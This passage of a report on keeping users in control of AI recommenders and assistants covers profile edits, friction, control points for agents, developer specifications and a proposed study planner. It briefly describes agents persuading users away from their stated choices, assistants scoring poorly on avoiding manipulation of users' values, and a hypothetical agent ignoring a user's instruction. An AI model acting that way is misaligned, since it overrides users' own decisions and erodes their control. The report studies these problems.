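The result in the third row is worse because the edit backfired. That system turns the profile and each film's description into lists of numbers and recommends the films whose numbers are closest to the profile's. A sentence rejecting mysteries is still about mysteries, so it moves the profile's numbers closer to theirs. On a job site built this way, Marta could be shown more night shifts after writing "no night shifts" in her profile.

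The last row suggests a fix. The model had only a title and a short description of each film, which seldom mention what happens to the dog. When the researchers labelled each film, the effect grew tenfold. Having the language model rewrite the whole profile also worked better than adding a sentence, probably because the rewrite removed remarks that contradicted the request.

Zhou and colleagues did not test real users, and a larger model or one trained for the task might do better. They measured the ranking right after each edit, but a working system would keep learning, and a month of clicks might outweigh the edit. They note that their tests don't cover requests such as "do not encourage me to watch more than two movies per week". Such a request concerns the system's aim, whereas editing Marta's profile changes only the recommender's information about her. It still ranks films by the rating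 it predicts she will give.

### Making people think first

Friction is a deliberate pause or extra step before a person accepts a suggestion. It is meant to protect each individual choice, and it doesn't change the system's aim or learning rule.

Much of the research follows an experiment by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 people to replace an ingredient in a meal to cut its carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some people saw its suggestion at once, with an explanation. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion or click to ask for it. These three "cognitive forcing" designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions but didn't eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. The benefit was also smaller for people who are less fond of thinking hard,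 and they may need the help most.

Asking people for their own view first can also make them too attached to it. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and found it less useful. But most of the analysts described earlier who had stated a preference still gave it up when the agent argued against it. Recording a view first doesn't guarantee that people will judge correctly whether to keep it.

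The kind of friction also seems to matter. Majeed Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) compared seven ways of making beginner programmers engage with AI-written code in a study of 82 people, then tested the best ones with 42. The most effective was a dialogue that, unlike a countdown, required learners to work out what each step should do before the assistant revealed the code for it.

All of this takes time. If Owen pauses for 30 seconds on each of 100 insurance claims, he loses 50 minutes. If the pauses help him catch two more of his agent's mistakes, he has spent 25 minutes on each. That is worthwhile when a family's house is at stake, but not when the mistake is a misspelt street name. If the pauses also make him reject one correct recommendation, as the X-ray study suggests they might, the net gain is a single claim. It makes sense to save friction for decisions that have serious consequences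 or are hard to reverse. An operator that earns money from quick acceptance has a reason to put it elsewhere, such as in front of the "cancel" button.

### Deciding where the AI comes in

Even with friction, people are still reacting to an answer that the software has already chosen. Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, wants tools to be "directable", so that the user decides where, when and how AI contributes to her reasoning. He criticises systems that recommend something and then defend it. He prefers tools that help a person test her own ideas, for example by finding evidence for and against an option she has raised. Marta could ask only for the strongest reasons not to become an interpreter, without asking the AI which career to choose. Koon argues for this design but does not test it.

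*Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2025) reports an experiment in which 74 doctors, nurses and other healthcare workers had ten minutes to improve a program that predicted type 2 diabetes from flawed medical records. Half worked on the data directly, choosing which measurements to include and setting upper and lower limits for each. The other half reviewed corrections that the software proposed and approved them with one click.

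Of the participants with direct control, 84% made the program more accurate, compared with 67% of the others. With 37 people in each group, that is a difference of about six, but the gap in accuracy itself was very unlikely to be due to chance. Direct control took more clicks and didn't significantly change how much people trusted the program. Some participants found it worrying, and one said there was "too much risk" in changing medical data directly. Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend combining both methods and letting users undo their changes.

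The result favours hands-on control rather than approval, but these people had two advantages that Marta lacks. They knew a lot about diabetes, and the program showed them an accuracy score after each attempt. They also couldn't choose the aim, which was always accuracy.

AI agents that write software pose the problem in another form, because they may take hundreds of steps before anyone looks. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that an agent should stop at "control points", where the task could go in different directions, and let the user redirect it. It could then handle the smaller steps alone. They propose a measure of how well an agent responds:

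S = E[sim(τ′, τ\*)]

Here τ′ is the series of steps the agent takes after the user intervenes, and τ\* is the series she wanted. "sim" measures how similar the two are, and E averages over many interventions. If a user tells an agent to keep the existing database and the agent builds a new one anyway, the score for that intervention is low. A second measure compares the points where the agent stops with those an expert would have chosen.

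These are proposals, and Wang and colleagues say current coding agents support this kind of control only weakly. Users mostly get to accept or reject finished work. The measure also requires someone to write down what the user wanted, which is easier for a database project than for a career decision.

The experiment on analysts shows another way for control points to fail. Its four choices of method were good points for an agent to stop and ask, and the analysts did make those choices, but they usually chose the side their agent argued for. An agent that stops to ask and then recommends an answer may leave the user with little more than a chance to agree. Under Koon's approach, the agent would set out both options and their consequences, and state its preference only when the user asked. The same experiment could test this by adding a second group whose agents didn't take sides.

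### What developers promise

Companies that make chat assistants also publish rules for how the assistants should treat users. In its *Model Spec* (October 2025), OpenAI promises to "maximize users' autonomy" as far as is safe and feasible. It connects autonomy with people's ability to use and customise the tool, which is narrower than the ability to form aims they endorse on reflection. Users can override some default behaviour but not the top-level rules.

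OpenAI can also change the document. Its *Model Release Notes* record an update on 18 August 2026 that added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a page that tracks such changes, lists another on 29 October with clearer guidance on memory and personalisation. Users didn't make these changes, though they may well be improvements.

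Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, comes closer to this report's sense of autonomy. Anthropic wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, even if it voices concerns first. It also wants Claude not to encourage reliance that isn't in a person's interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, which is the endorsement test discussed earlier and has the same weakness. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but if she has said that she wants to improve, Claude should take that into account.

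The constitution also says that Claude should generally follow restrictions set by "operators", the companies that build products on Claude, if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them. Users may not be able to see these instructions. Marta's employer could therefore limit a career adviser built on Claude to the company's own vacancies. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should still tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere. That would protect Marta if she asked about the interpreting course, but if she didn't think to ask, she might never learn that the adviser couldn't discuss it.

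Anthropic admits that Claude may not always behave as the constitution intends, so outsiders need to test its promises. One such test, *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), by Benjamin Sturgeon, Daniel Samuelson and colleagues, used language models to simulate users' messages and to grade assistants' replies on six kinds of behaviour, including asking clarifying questions, leaving important decisions to the user and encouraging learning. The assistants' support for users' agency was low to moderate overall. Anthropic's models had the best average score but the worst score for avoiding attempts to manipulate users' values, so a good average can hide a failure on the behaviour that matters most for users' control.

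That test came out before the constitution, so it can't show whether publishing it made a difference. The conversations Sharma and colleagues studied also date from the month before the constitution was published, and their study wasn't independent of Anthropic. An outside group could repeat both studies on newer models, but it would need Anthropic's data for the second.

In July 2026 Anthropic gave users a dashboard for examining their own habits. According to Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026), it shows when they use Claude and what for, over periods of up to a year. It occasionally displays questions, such as what they want to keep doing themselves even if Claude could do it faster. Users can set quiet hours or break reminders, and can dismiss both. Axios' *Anthropic's Reflection* (2026) compares the tool to the screen-time reports on phones.

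Decent evidence suggests that limits people set for themselves can work. For *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song gave about 2,000 smartphone users an app that measured their use, and let some of them set daily limits. Those who could set limits spent about 22 minutes a day less on social media and other tempting apps, a fall of 16%. But these limits were harder to get round than Anthropic's reminders, because people who reached a limit generally had to wait before carrying on. Anthropic's announcement includes no trial of its tool.

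Marta would also want to know about more than time. The dashboard might show her that a tenth of her conversations were about work, but not that she stopped mentioning interpreting in March, or what Claude had said the week before. Claude writes the summary, and Anthropic's *See your monthly recap* warns that the proportions may be inaccurate. According to the same help page, users can disable the recap only by turning off the memory that Claude builds from their chats.

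### A study planner that has to ask

The best of these controls could go into a single product. Owen, who now wants to teach maths, is aiming for 8 points in statistics and 4 in programming. The course provider would rather he did the reverse, because it earns a fee for placing programmers. A planner that kept Owen in charge of the aim would need at least these rules:

1. **Owen sets the aim.** Before he sees any lessons, he enters his targets, his reason for them and any limits, such as five hours a week. The planner ranks lessons only by how much they help him reach those targets within those limits. The provider's fee plays no part.
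2. **Guesses stay separate.** The planner may infer that Owen's aim has changed, but it can't act on that until he agrees. It states each guess in a sentence, together with the evidence for it. Claude's memory already has a suitable format, since Anthropic changed it in July 2026 from a daily summary to separate entries.
3. **Some menus are neutral.** Every third menu offers equal numbers of lessons in both subjects, in random order. Only Owen's picks from these menus count as evidence about his aim, because the planner's own ranking influences the others.
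4. **Owen reviews the aim regularly.** Every 12 weeks the planner asks him to write down what he wants before it shows him its guesses. He can then accept or reject each one. If he doesn't answer, the aim stays the same.
5. **Owen can go back.** He can restore any earlier aim. The planner then deletes the guesses it has made since that date but keeps its record of what he has learned. Otherwise it would soon propose the same change again, or teach him the same lessons twice.

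Suppose Owen gets three menus a week. By the first review he has seen 36, of which 12 were neutral, and he picked programming from nine of those 12. Someone with no preference would have about a 7% chance (299/4,096) of picking it at least that often, so the planner asks whether he wants a higher target for programming instead of assuming he does. Owen has just written that he wants to teach maths. He notices that nearly all his picks were projects, and that the statistics lessons on those menus were mostly exercises. He keeps his target and asks for statistics projects. A planner that learned directly from his clicks would have moved him towards software.

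The provider should also test the planner before release, as Zhou and colleagues tested film profiles. It could raise and lower a target for a sample of learners and check that the lessons change to match. Requests for less of a subject need particular attention, since requests for less were the ones that backfired.

The planner would still miss some failures. Owen might approve a series of small changes, from (8, 4) to (7, 5) and so on, and reach the provider's target after four reviews. Showing him his first target beside the latest one would reveal the drift, but it wouldn't help him decide which to trust if the lessons had changed what he wants. He may also get used to the reviews and approve changes without reading them. Randomizing the order of options on the neutral menus wouldn't correct for the provider making lessons more enjoyable in one subject than in the other.

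The rules also work only if the provider follows them. Owen can't see the score, so he would need an outside auditor to detect any change to it and an enforceable right to have the change reversed.

Finally, the planner can recommend only what is in its catalogue. Owen would learn more about whether he wants to teach from a week in a school than from any statistics project, but the provider doesn't sell that, so the planner can't recommend it. He could approve every step, reach (8, 4) on schedule, and still not know whether he likes teaching.
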